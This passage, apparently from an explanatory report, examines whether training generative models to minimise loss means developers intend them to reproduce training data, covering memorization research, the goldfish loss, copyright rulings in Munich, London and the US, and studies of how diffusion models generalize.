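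The artists' claim that a diffusion model's primary objective is to reconstruct its training images describes this optimum quite well. Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, conclude that any creativity people see in diffusion models comes from failing to minimise the training loss perfectly. If a company trained a large enough image model until its training loss could fall no further, the model would only output training images, picked at random.

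But a very low training loss doesn't guarantee copies. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified network for which the whole course of training can be calculated. At one stage, the network's training loss is almost zero but its samples aren't copies of training pictures. This happens because the network lowers the loss by adding a narrow correction around each training picture, and the paths that generation follows miss those corrections. The samples aren't good pictures either, because by then the network no longer captures the data's general statistics. If training continues long enough, this network does reach the solution that memorizes. Released image generators tend to stop well short of the lowest possible training loss, for reasons that depend on their design and training.

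### Seeing each text only once

The argument so far applies to a model that can train on a fixed set of data until it has memorized every item. Large language models often make only one pass through their training set, which *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) describes as standard for recent models.

In a single pass through the data (one epoch), the training program calculates the loss on each text before it adjusts the weights for that text. Each loss therefore measures performance on unseen text, unless the text duplicates an earlier one. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) argues that drawing examples this way is practically identical to drawing fresh ones from the source distribution, so the average training loss over recent batches should be about the same as the test loss. On average, each update also pushes the weights in the direction that would lower the expected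 loss.

The copier does badly if it goes through the three-sentence corpus once and is scored on each sentence before counting it. After "the cat sat", it assigns probability 1 to "sat" following "the cat", so its loss becomes infinite when the next sentence is "the cat ran". Every model in the earlier table had an advantage because it was scored on sentences it had already counted.

Storing a text can still reduce the total loss if the text appears again. For example, a model might have a loss of about 3 per token on a 50-token passage, or 150 in total, and storing the passage might cut this to 5. If the passage appears once, storing it saves nothing, because the program has already recorded the loss of 150. If it appears ten times and the model stores it after the first, the total falls from 1,500 to 195. A single pass through the data therefore directly rewards memorization only for passages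 that recur.

But each update still raises the probability of the text just seen, whether or not that text will ever be useful again.

 

This is the first reply to the single-pass argument. *Gap-K%* (2026) proposes using this effect to detect training data. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) measures how much of each batch a model has memorized at the update that uses it, and finds that larger models generally memorize their training data faster.

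Much of this memory is short-lived. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracks which email addresses researchers could extract from models during training. Many models continually memorized and forgot addresses. Some forgotten addresses became extractable again when later training texts shared fragments with them. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues traced the forgetting to updates on other texts, which counteract what the model has learned about a duplicated passage. They think this is why such a passage has to appear so many times before the model can recite it.

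The second reply is that real training repeats some texts. The data contains duplicates, which make memorization more likely, and developers sometimes go through all or part of it several times. *One Epoch Is All You Need* points out that training for E epochs is roughly the same as one pass through E shuffled copies of the data. With multiple epochs, every text recurs, so storing any of them can reduce the loss when it reappears. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021), memorization scores rose consistently with each additional pass for about 59% of the examples in a collection of news articles, and no example's score fell significantly.

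Models show fewer signs of memorization when they make few passes over their training data. *Position* (2026) reports that attempts to detect which texts the Pythia models trained on barely beat random guessing, partly because those models made little more than one pass over their data. It adds that when a model seems to have memorized a text that appeared only once, it has often reconstructed a template or a common pattern.

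The expected loss itself can reward storing a text that appears only once. Shah and colleagues explain an argument by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman about data with many rare categories. Suppose one example in a training set of a million is the only one of its category. The category might make up about a millionth of the source distribution, so that more examples will probably turn up and remembering this one will help. Or it might be far rarer, so that remembering the example does little good. The learner can't distinguish these cases, so its best policy is to remember. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) sets up a next-symbol version, in which each group of examples has its own hidden string of bits. If the strings follow no pattern, a learner can predict the next bit of a string only if it has stored what it saw of that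 string. In both settings, storage lowers the expected loss because it helps with new examples, so memorization isn't by itself a sign that copying was the target.

### What was GPT-3's objective?

The difference between the two losses also causes trouble for anyone who wants to say what a particular model's objective was. OpenAI's GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced, has 175 billion weights and learned by next-token prediction. People who study AI alignment have debated at least four ways to state its objective:

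- Predict the next word.
- Predict the next word, supposing that the text is typical internet text from 2019.
- Predict the next word, supposing that the text is a random draw from the training dataset, with the weights OpenAI gave to its different parts.
- Do the same, but count only the text that GPT-3 actually saw, since some of what OpenAI collected never came up in training.

The two versions that mention the dataset are closest to what OpenAI did. But they include no standard for predictions on prompts outside the dataset, so under them GPT-3 can't do badly at its objective on a new prompt. Anyone who worries that a model might perform well in training and then pursue something else needs a standard that still applies after training.

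One reply is that this is true but not a problem. The objective is defined only on the data that OpenAI used. We can ask what loss GPT-3 would have received on other text if OpenAI had trained it on that text, but it did not actually receive one. On this view the last two versions are also the same, because "the training data" just means the data the model saw. Another reply is to ask what kind of model the developers wanted and why they expected training to produce it, instead of looking for the one true objective.

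The first reply seems right as an account of what the training program did, and it limits what follows from premise 1. If the objective covers only the training data, copying that data's frequencies is the best possible solution, but this gives no reason to expect copying anywhere else. An objective of predicting internet text in general does apply to new prompts, but a copier predicts that text poorly. An argument that moves from "the loss is lowest for a copier" to "the model should copy when people use it" has to use the narrow objective in its first half and the broad one in its second.

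### How close real models come

Izzo measured how far the Pythia models are from the empirical optimum by comparing their predictions with the observed frequencies for a large sample of contexts, chosen so that short and repeated ones were well represented. The distance is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. It was 0.0056 or less for 20% of the sample, and agreement generally improved with larger models and more training.

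That is weak evidence for premise 1, because most of the best matches were things like code boilerplate and markup, including one fragment that occurs 6.4 million times. After a context that common, the observed frequencies and the true probabilities are nearly equal, so a model that minimised either loss would match them. The optima of the two losses differ much only for rare contexts, and there the models were far from the empirical optimum. Among the worst-fitting tenth of the sample, the typical context occurred twice and had only one continuation. One of them, "there are some pretty serious challenges, like", occurs once in the corpus, so the empirical optimum would give the next token a probability of 1. The prediction of the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion weights, was about as uncertain as a choice among 470 equally likely tokens, and it gave the actual token almost no probability.

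The width of a model's final layer limits which combinations of predictions it can make, but this isn't what stops the Pythia models from matching the observed frequencies. Izzo fitted an unconstrained approximation with the same width as a medium-sized Pythia model, and it matched the frequencies far better than even the largest model did. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because he fitted the approximation to about 84,000 contexts, whereas the real models made around 300 billion predictions in training. The Pythia models are also much smaller than today's leading ones, which may have more room for rare passages.

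Premise 1 is therefore true in an idealised case, where a model with unlimited capacity trains on a fixed dataset until its loss can't fall any further. Image generators usually train on the same pictures many times, so there is a real risk that they approach this case, and experiments can measure how close a given model comes. For a language model that sees most texts once, the premise holds for passages that recur often and fails for most others, because the model gets a low loss on a text it hasn't seen by using what it has learned about how similar texts usually go.

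## What the designers intend

Even where copying the data would minimise the training loss, we need premise 2 to infer that anyone intends the copying. Premise 2 holds that whoever sets a loss intends what would minimise it, but people often set scores without intending whatever would optimise them.

### A score as a means

A chemistry teacher sets an exam because she wants her students to learn chemistry. The surest way to get full marks is to memorise a leaked answer sheet. She doesn't intend her students to do that, although she wrote the questions, chose the marking scheme and told everyone to aim for the highest score they could get. If she hears that the answers have leaked, she writes new questions.

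Developers of language models want a system that can answer questions, translate and write code, but nobody knows how to write a formula for those abilities that a training program could calculate. The probability a model gives to the next word is easy to calculate, and a model needs a good deal of grammar and factual knowledge to predict that word well across billions of different texts. Developers therefore train the model to predict the next word as a way to get those abilities.

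A defender of premise 2 can argue that people intend their means as well as their ends. The student who recites a poem to pass an exam does intend to recite it. By the same reasoning, developers intend the loss to fall, and a lower loss on a text means a higher probability for that exact text. This is correct, but developers can intend a lower loss without intending the minimum, just as a dieter can intend to weigh less without intending to weigh nothing. Developers rely on the model lowering the loss by learning things that carry over to other texts, which it can do without reaching the minimum.

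One test of whether a developer intends to reproduce its training data is whether it would still train the model if it already had a copy. A developer has a perfect copy of every training text on its own disks before training starts, and it trains the model anyway, at enormous cost. It also would not need a model to supply the public with copies, since a search engine can return the exact text far more cheaply. A company might conceivably want a product that hands out other people's articles while seeming to do something else, but showing that would take specific evidence.

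### How developers handle copying

Developers usually judge a model by its performance on data held out of training, and someone who wanted copies would have little reason to hold anything out. This evidence is weaker for a model that sees each text once, because its training loss and held-out loss are then nearly the same. Developers also treat recall on a test as a kind of cheating. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI's GPT-3 team treated 13-word runs shared between the training data and a test as a sign of contamination.

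Developers also remove duplicates from the training data, which is a common way to reduce memorization, according to *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024). But a developer might do this only to avoid paying to process the same page twice, so by itself it's weak evidence of an intent to prevent memorization. By contrast, The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that the company drew on "higher quality" sources, including Times articles, more often during training. If so, OpenAI made those articles easier for the model to recite, but a developer who only wanted a model that writes well would have had the same reason to favour them.

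Companies can filter at a later stage by rejecting certain prompts, training the model to refuse requests for copyrighted text, or checking each answer against a database before the user sees it. These filters may not remove the stored text from the weights, so they are evidence only of what the company wants in the output. Even if a company installs them purely to avoid lawsuits, fear of a lawsuit is still a reason for not wanting to hand out copies.

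### The goldfish loss

The clearest evidence comes from developers who changed the loss itself. Hans and colleagues' goldfish loss leaves out about one token in every k. It works as follows:

1. The training program runs the model over the whole passage as usual, so each prediction can draw on every earlier token.
2. At each position, the program takes the preceding 13 tokens and puts them through a hash function. This turns them into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for the same tokens.
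3. If the number is below 1/k, the program ignores the loss at that position. With k = 4, it ignores about a quarter of the tokens.
4. The program averages the loss over the remaining positions and adjusts the weights.

In symbols, with $G_i$ equal to 1 for a token that counts and 0 for one that doesn't, and |G| the number that count, the loss is

$$L_{\text{goldfish}} = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_i G_i \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

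Suppose the program ignores "stove" in the sentence about the kettle. The model still reads "stove" when it predicts the words that follow, but training never raises the probability of "stove" at that point. When the model later generates text from the same opening, it must predict the word from what it learned elsewhere. If it predicts "hob", its text no longer matches the original.

The hash makes the program ignore the same tokens each time a passage recurs, even when a news article turns up on another site under a different header. If the program instead picked a fresh random quarter of the tokens each time, the chance of ignoring a particular token on all ten appearances of a passage would be about one in a million, so the model would eventually learn the whole passage.

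Hans and colleagues consider a memorized passage in which the model assigns each token a probability of 0.999. Sampling from the model would then reproduce 256 tokens in a row about 77% of the time. If training had ignored every third token, and the model could guess each of those with a probability of 0.95, the chance would fall to about 1%. For a run of only 16 tokens, the chance would fall from 98% to 75%, so the model would still usually reproduce short phrases.

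In their harshest experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. With the ordinary loss, it memorized 84 of the articles word for word, and with the goldfish loss (k = 4) it memorized none. They also trained a smaller model on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. With the goldfish loss and k at 3 or 4, its output mostly overlapped with those passages about as much as the output of a model that had never seen them. The goldfish models did about as well as the others on standard benchmarks, though they needed more text to reach the same loss on held-out data.

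These results suggest that long verbatim recall isn't a means to what developers want, since a model can lose nearly all of it and stay about as useful. The models tested were small, however, and Cooper and Grimmelmann cite research suggesting that some memorization may be necessary for good generalization. But the goldfish loss doesn't remove everything a model has stored about a text, since Hans and colleagues could still often tell which texts their models had trained on. A model might therefore keep the useful part of its memory while losing the ability to recite.

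A Swiss project has since used a variant of the goldfish loss at full scale, training two open models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). The team planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, up to 128 times in the training data. When given the start of a passage, the models produced continuations with an average overlap with the original of about 0.18, on a scale where 1 is a perfect copy. They scored roughly the same on passages they had never seen. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports scores above 0.95 for most passages after 128 exposures, using the ordinary loss and a model with 8 billion weights. It reports scores below 0.4 with the goldfish loss, even though training ignored only 2% of the tokens.

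Apertus did reproduce some texts. Of 10,672 test passages, 22 scored 0.7 or higher, and all 22 came from classics such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. These works appear across the web with slightly different line breaks, which change the hash. The program so ignored different tokens in different versions, and the model could learn the whole text from the versions combined.

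Apertus is a counterexample to premise 2. Its developers trained it by next-token prediction and tried to stop it from reciting its training text. They replaced the ordinary loss with the goldfish loss, which skips some tokens but is still lowest when the model reproduces all the others. Premise 2 therefore implies that they intended to reproduce most of the tokens in every passage, which they plainly didn't. So the counterexample holds even though they changed the loss, and the change doesn't show that anyone who keeps the ordinary loss must want the copies.

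The example doesn't show what OpenAI or any other company intends. It does support critics' fair point that a company that knows an easy way to reduce recall and doesn't use it has chosen to put up with more copying than it had to. Under Ashton's "implicit aim" clause, that would be direct intent. As with Mr Barrett and the prison wall, the clause seems too broad here, and it is more accurate to say that the company tolerates the copies.

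### Text that developers want kept

Developers want models to reproduce some text exactly. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of the alphabetical list of the fifty US states, where a model that inserts "West Dakota" is wrong. Hans and colleagues also want models to reproduce short phrases. They chose 13 tokens for the hash partly because, with only 7, a model might never learn to finish "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power".

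For a text like the US Constitution, the tests for direct intent mostly come out positive. When a user asks for the First Amendment, the developer presumably wants the model to give the real wording rather than an equally readable paraphrase. If the model kept getting it wrong, the developer could give it a search tool to get the same result. But once the search tool worked, the developer would have no further reason to care whether the weights also held the text, because recall from training is just one way to give the user a correct quotation.

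This is an intent to reproduce certain texts that happen to be in the training data. It doesn't extend to the rest of the data, most of which nobody will ever ask a model to quote. But a company with this intent can't truthfully say that all recall is unwanted.

### What developers have said

OpenAI responded to the Times's lawsuit in a public statement in January 2024, calling regurgitation "a rare bug that we are working to drive to zero". It accused the newspaper of manipulating prompts, often by including long excerpts from the articles it wanted the model to reproduce. That month, in a case about song lyrics, Anthropic told the court that typical users don't ask its model Claude for existing lyrics, which they can find more easily on the web. Both companies pointed out that their terms of use forbid attempts to extract such material.

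These are statements by defendants, so they carry less weight than what the companies do. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the terms of use little weight, since pirate sites also remind their users not to infringe. They also note that a company that calls something a bug concedes that its system does it and that the company is responsible for fixing it. Users can extract a memorized text only if it is already in the model, whatever they type.

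OpenAI has also taken different positions in different forums. In a German court, it argued that its models don't store specific pieces of training data and only learn general patterns. That is hard to reconcile with its description of a known bug that makes them recite articles. Neither position suggests that OpenAI wanted the recitations, but describing them as a bug shows that it knew about them.

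### Does foreseeing recall make it intended?

A developer who doesn't want its model to recite training data may still know that it will. The virtual-certainty test from English murder cases is useful for judging whether the developer obliquely intends that recitation, though the test isn't a rule of copyright law.

The argument that training a model to imitate data amounts to an intent to reproduce it begins with what developers know. Researchers have been publishing ways to extract training data for years, and developers build filters against copied output, which they wouldn't do if they thought it would never happen. Even if only one answer in a million contained a long copied passage, a service that gave a billion answers would produce about a thousand such answers, and it would be practically certain to produce at least one.

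On the other side, a developer can be certain that its model will recite something without thinking it likely to recite any particular novel, and copyright claims concern particular works. A man who bombs a crowd can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know who would die, because killing any of them is murder. But plenty of what models recite is scripture, software licences and other text that nobody minds seeing copied, so a developer can be certain that its model will recite text without being certain that this will wrong anyone. Whether a model outputs a stored passage also depends on what users ask for and on the filters.

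Both arguments are partly right, because storing a text and printing it are different results. Developers who train a large model on the open web in the usual way can be virtually certain that the weights will hold some copyrighted passages, so they obliquely intend that storage in aggregate. They can be that certain about a specific work only if they have good reason to expect its storage, for example because the work is famous and widely duplicated, or because someone has already shown that the model can reproduce it. For output, much depends on how the company responds once it knows of a problem. A company that receives a complaint about a song and leaves the model able to print it is in a much worse position than one that never knew.

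### Where copyright law asks about intent

Cooper and Grimmelmann explain that US liability for making an infringing copy is strict, so it applies whether or not the person intended to infringe or knew that they might be infringing. A novelist who unknowingly writes out someone else's chapter can infringe. Developers deliberately copy works when they assemble a training set. The companies concede this and defend it as fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed uses. But copying works for training doesn't show that they want the model to produce further copies.

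State of mind matters more when users make the copies. Contributory liability, for helping someone else infringe, requires at least knowledge of the infringement. A company is liable for inducing its users' infringements if it distributes a product with the purpose of promoting them, as the US Supreme Court held in its 2005 decision against the file-sharing company Grokster. The artists suing Stability AI rely on this rule when they allege that the company designed its model to promote infringement. Whether a company had that purpose is the question in copyright law closest to premise 2. To answer it, a court would look for evidence such as advertising and internal messages, and the choice of a training loss would be weak evidence.

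US statutory damages for copyright infringement normally run from $750 to $30,000 per work, but can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, which includes reckless disregard of the copyright holder's rights. For 1,000 articles, wilfulness raises the maximum from $30 million to $150 million.

AI companies have often compared their models to video recorders. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that Sony wasn't liable for what people taped at home, because its recorders had substantial lawful uses. Cooper and Grimmelmann doubt the comparison. A video recorder will tape any programme equally well, whereas a model that has memorized one article and not another can reproduce only the first. More importantly, Sony sold machines that contained no films. If a model's weights contain a copy of a work, the company made that copy itself, and the Sony defence doesn't cover people who make infringing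 copies.

### Munich and London

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI's weights did contain copies. GEMA, Germany's main music rights organisation, had sued because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine songs by well-known German writers almost word for word in response to simple prompts. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that the court compared the lyrics with the output and found them too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It concluded that the lyrics were in the models' parameters, even if only as probability values. EU law covers reproduction "by any means and in any form", so storing the lyrics this way still counted as reproduction. The court also held that the German exception for text and data mining didn't apply, because it covers the copies needed to assemble a dataset but not works that end up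 inside the model.

The court also held OpenAI, rather than the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the output, because OpenAI chose the training data, trained the models and ran them. Cooper and Grimmelmann make the same point on technical grounds, arguing that how much a model memorizes depends on choices about its data and training, and that nothing inherent in such models requires or prevents the memorization of a specific work. This control is a good reason to hold a developer responsible, but it isn't evidence of an aim, since a developer can make choices that affect how much a model memorizes without wanting it to memorize.

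The Munich ruling wasn't final when the court issued it, but the court has since taken the same approach to music. In July 2026, it barred the AI music company Suno from using certain songs, in a case involving hits such as "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young", according to ntv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026). The Freelance, published by a journalists' union branch, explains in *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which is still a copy even though it discards some detail. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has also suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini models.

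The High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion days before the first Munich ruling. In the English branch of Getty Images' dispute with Stability AI, it held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy", because its weights don't contain or reproduce the copyrighted works. Getty's claim concerned dealing in infringing copies, which under English law requires that the defendant knew or had reason to believe that the article was one. The defendant's knowledge matters only if there is a copy. Getty was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

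### The functional test

American courts haven't yet decided whether a model can be a copy of a work it has memorized, but they have rejected the broader claim that a model is automatically an infringing derivative work of everything it trained on. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict that under current law courts will most likely take a functional approach, treating a model as containing a copy of a work only when the work is easy to extract. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.) Lemley and Cooper consider this outcome unsatisfying as policy.

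On this test, the Munich and London courts could both be right about the result, if the lyrics were easy to get out of ChatGPT and Getty's photographs were hard to get out of Stable Diffusion. A model could also contain a copy of one book but not of another from the same dataset. It is hard to decide what counts as straightforward. Cooper and Grimmelmann imagine a model that reproduces a text 10% of the time for one prompt and 73% of the time for another, and the Times's prompts ranged from a sentence to several paragraphs of the original article. The developer's intentions don't affect the result, so a company could fail the test despite working hard to prevent recall, or pass it despite wanting copies if it trained its model badly.

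### The American training cases

Most of the American litigation is about whether training itself is fair use. In 2025 two federal judges in California held that it was, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, although the judge in the Meta case stressed that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. Thomson Reuters won its case against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool. An appeals court upheld that ruling on 29 September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The court expressly said that this was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes.

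The largest dispute is a set of cases against OpenAI and Microsoft that are together before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. On 4 September, the Authors Guild (2026) and its co-plaintiffs asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The companies have also filed motions of their own. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein approved 56 briefs from outside parties on 6 November. He had not ruled on the motions by mid-November.

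Courts deciding fair use consider the purpose of the use, so both sides have had to say what the training was for. OpenAI and Microsoft say that their models learn from the works rather than reproducing them. The news publishers replied in October that the purpose was the same as their own, delivering news to readers. *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (PayAuthors, 2026) summarises their brief, which covers both training and systems that look up articles to answer a question. The publishers' argument about purpose is stronger for the look-up systems, because a company that builds a system to fetch an article clearly wants the article's content in the answer. But that system would work the same way if the model had never trained on the article.

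The publishers also argue that OpenAI designed its text-extraction software to remove copyright information. US law prohibits this only if someone does it intentionally and knows, or has reason to know, that it will help infringement. On this claim, then, the court may have to examine what the designers had in mind. An engineer could also remove bylines and footers simply because they are clutter repeated on every page.

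The publishers say the companies' own experts admitted that the models didn't need news content to generalize. If so, the companies can't easily defend any memorized articles as an unavoidable result of building a capable model. But the admission would show only that the companies could have done without the articles. They may have wanted the articles for their facts or the quality of their prose, and a model can learn from both without being able to reproduce the articles.

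## When image generators copy and when they compose

Diffusion models are the best case for premise 1, because the solution with the lowest training loss can output only training pictures. A trained model that produces new pictures hasn't reached that solution, and we can ask what it learned instead.

By 2023, Carlini's team and other researchers had recovered training pictures from released image generators. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, summarise this work as showing that Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL·E can reproduce a non-negligible portion of their training data. Nobody can afford to retrain systems of that size dozens of times to find out what makes a model copy rather than produce a new picture, so researchers train small models on datasets whose size they control.

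### Two networks that never saw the same face

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) removed duplicates from a collection of celebrity photographs and made two training sets with no picture in common. They trained one network on each set, then had both generate images from the same random noise.

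With 1 to 100 pictures in each set, each network produced near-copies of its own training pictures. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled particular training pictures but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that no longer resembled either network's training pictures.

The agreement between the two networks is stronger evidence of generalization than a low loss on held-out pictures. Two networks that had stored different faces should turn the same noise into different faces. Since these two agreed, what they learned hardly depended on which 100,000 pictures they were trained on. With training sets that large, they also removed noise equally well from training pictures and held-out pictures, whereas networks with small training sets did much better on the pictures they had trained on.

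The two networks had the same design and could make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that either had learned the true distribution of faces. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that the networks shared a bias. In effect, the networks break a noisy picture down into wave-like patterns that follow the contours of objects and fill the even areas between them, then keep the patterns that stand out from the noise and shrink the rest. Networks did this even when trained on artificial pictures for which another method works better, so the bias must come from the network and the training procedure. The bias suits photographs, which is probably why 100,000 faces were enough.

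### Good pictures first, copies later

The length of training matters as well as the amount of data. Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale photographs of faces, each 32 by 32 pixels. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 faces and scored how closely these resembled real ones as a group.

They also counted copies. For each generated face, they found the two nearest training faces, measuring distance pixel by pixel, and counted it as a copy if the nearest was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. For example, a face at distances of 2 and 10 would be a copy because the ratio is 0.2, but one at distances of 8 and 10 would count as new because the ratio is 0.8.

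This rule can miss copies. If the training set contains two nearly identical photographs, a slightly blurred copy of one will be about equally far from both, so the rule will classify it as new. The rule may also miss a copy shifted a few pixels to the left.

Networks with about 4 million weights started to produce good new faces after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of how many pictures they were trained on. They started to copy their training pictures after about 300 steps per picture, so a network trained on 1,000 pictures would start copying after about 300,000 steps. A network trained on fewer than about 330 pictures would start copying before it could produce good new faces.

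Networks trained on more pictures start copying later, and repetition alone does not explain the delay. The training program used up to 512 pictures at each step, so after 300 steps per picture a network had processed each one about 150,000 times, whether it had 1,000 pictures or 10,000. The start of copying might therefore have depended only on the number of repetitions. To test this, Bonnaire and colleagues used every picture at every step, so that after any given number of steps all the networks had processed each of their pictures equally often. The networks with more pictures still started copying later, in proportion to the size of their training sets.

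Doubling a network's width, which roughly quadruples the number of weights, halved both the time to good pictures and the time to the first copies. The figure of 300 steps per picture won't apply to commercial models, which mostly train with a faster method. In tests of that method on artificial data, the same two stages appeared after far fewer steps.

### Why the smooth part comes first

The two one-pixel "pictures" at −1 and +1 help explain the delay. At a noise level of 0.1, the empirical optimum for them is almost a vertical step. Its estimate jumps from −0.96 to +0.96 as the noisy pixel moves from −0.02 to +0.02. With more training points, the optimum becomes a staircase, with a step between each pair of neighbours. The best denoiser for the source distribution is a smooth slope through the middle of the staircase. Adding data makes the steps smaller and more numerous but hardly changes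 the slope.

Neural networks tend to learn broad slopes quickly and sharp steps slowly, a tendency known as spectral bias. Bonnaire and colleagues analysed it in a simplified network where only the last layer learns. The error of such a network splits into components that shrink independently, each at its own rate:

$$e_k(\tau) = e_k(0)\,e^{-\lambda_k \tau}$$

Here τ is the training time and $\lambda_k$ is the rate for component k. Suppose the slope has a rate of 1 and the steps have a rate of 0.001. At τ = 5, less than 1% of the error in the slope is left, compared with 99.5% of the error in the steps.

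When the network has far more weights than training examples, the rates at which it learns fall into two widely separated groups. The fast rates don't depend on the number of examples, so the model starts producing good pictures after the same amount of training whatever the size of the dataset. The slow rates are roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples, so doubling the data roughly doubles the time it takes to learn the steps.

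If the training set is large enough relative to the network, the network can't represent the staircase and won't copy however long it trains. A diffusion model can therefore avoid copying either because training stops in time or because the network lacks the capacity.

### How a local rule makes new pictures

This explains when new pictures appear but doesn't predict what they will look like. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) can predict individual pictures, at least for small networks.

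The theory covers convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images, which have two restrictions. The first is locality, which means the network computes each pixel only from a window of nearby pixels. The second is translation symmetry, which means the network applies the same rule everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

A network with these restrictions can't match the empirical optimum, which compares the whole noisy picture with whole training pictures. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best that it can do. For each pixel of the noisy picture, the restricted optimum does the following:

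1. It takes the window of noisy pixels around that pixel.
2. It compares the window with every patch of the same size from anywhere in the training pictures.
3. It gives each patch a weight according to how likely that patch is to have been the original.
4. It guesses the weighted average of the patches' centre pixels.

This is the formula for the optimal denoiser with patches in place of whole pictures. Because each pixel has its own weights, distant parts of the output can follow different training pictures.

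| Restrictions on the denoiser | What it can generate |
|---|---|
| None | Training pictures |
| Translation symmetry only | Training pictures, possibly shifted |
| Locality only | Mosaics of patches that keep their original positions |
| Both | Mosaics of patches from any position |

In Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example, the training set consists of one all-black picture and one all-white picture. The unrestricted optimum can generate only those two. With both restrictions and a window of 3 by 3 pixels, each pixel in the finished picture only has to be black or white and match the majority colour in the window around it. A lone black dot on white fails, because eight of the nine pixels in its window are white. A black stripe two pixels wide passes, because six of the nine pixels in the window around each of its pixels are black. On a grid 32 pixels wide, with opposite edges joined, nearly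 five million patterns of vertical stripes meet this condition.

Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with trained networks by starting both from the same noise. The formula needs no training, but they had to match its window size to each network at each stage of generation. They scored its predictions by r², the share of the variation in pixel values that a prediction accounts for. On four standard datasets, the median r² was about 0.95 for the network the formula predicted best, and about 0.9 for several others.

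The formula also reproduces some typical mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in generation, the window is less than about five pixels wide, so one side of the picture can turn into a leg regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere.

Most modern image generators also use attention, which breaks the assumption of locality by letting distant parts of a picture affect each other. For one such model, the formula's median r² fell to 0.77. That score is less impressive than it sounds, because the unrestricted optimum, which only outputs training pictures, scored 0.48 on the same test. The formula often got the rough layout right, but the model produced a more coherent object. The formula therefore explains part of what models with attention do, and nobody has tested it on anything like a current commercial system.

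Locality can't be the whole explanation either. Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets, a type of convolutional network whose window can grow to cover the whole picture, and these networks did copy when training went on long enough. The two accounts are compatible if a network first learns something close to the local rule and only later, if ever, learns to match whole pictures, but neither team has shown that this happens.

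### Pictures that are neither copied nor new

Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, studied what happens between copying and novelty. He trained models on 38 different amounts of data from each of four standard datasets. From each model he generated four times as many pictures as it had trained on, and he sorted them into three groups:

- Memorized pictures closely match a training picture.
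- Spurious pictures match no training picture, but they closely match other pictures from the same model.
- Generalized pictures match neither.

Models trained on little data produced mostly memorized pictures. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the share of memorized pictures began to drop at about 2,000 training pictures and levelled off at about 16,000. For handwritten digits, the drop began at about 4,000 and ended at about 32,000. The share of generalized pictures rose steadily as the data grew, while the share of spurious pictures peaked during the shift from memorized to generalized pictures. Larger networks needed more data to complete this shift.

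One spurious picture shows a shirt with one sleeve. The model generated this shirt repeatedly, although it was not in the training set, which contained many shirts with two sleeves and many with none.

Pham shows that memorized and spurious pictures both behave as attractors, which means that if you add a moderate amount of noise to one and let the model remove it, you get the same picture back. The model therefore also returns to pictures that weren't in its training data, such as the one-sleeved shirt. So a tendency to return to the same picture, even from different starting noise, isn't by itself evidence of an intent to reproduce that data.

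Pham chose the cut-offs between the groups by eye and adjusted them for each amount of data, so the exact shares depend partly on his judgement. The overall trend agrees with what Kadkhodaie's and Bonnaire's teams found by other methods.

### Leaning towards the training data

A model can also treat its training pictures differently from other pictures without copying any of them. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, call this structural memorization. They added noise to training pictures and to held-out pictures, and measured how accurately several widely used research models restored each kind. Their measure is the relative gap between the two errors:

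$$G = \frac{L_{\text{held-out}} - L_{\text{train}}}{L_{\text{train}}}$$

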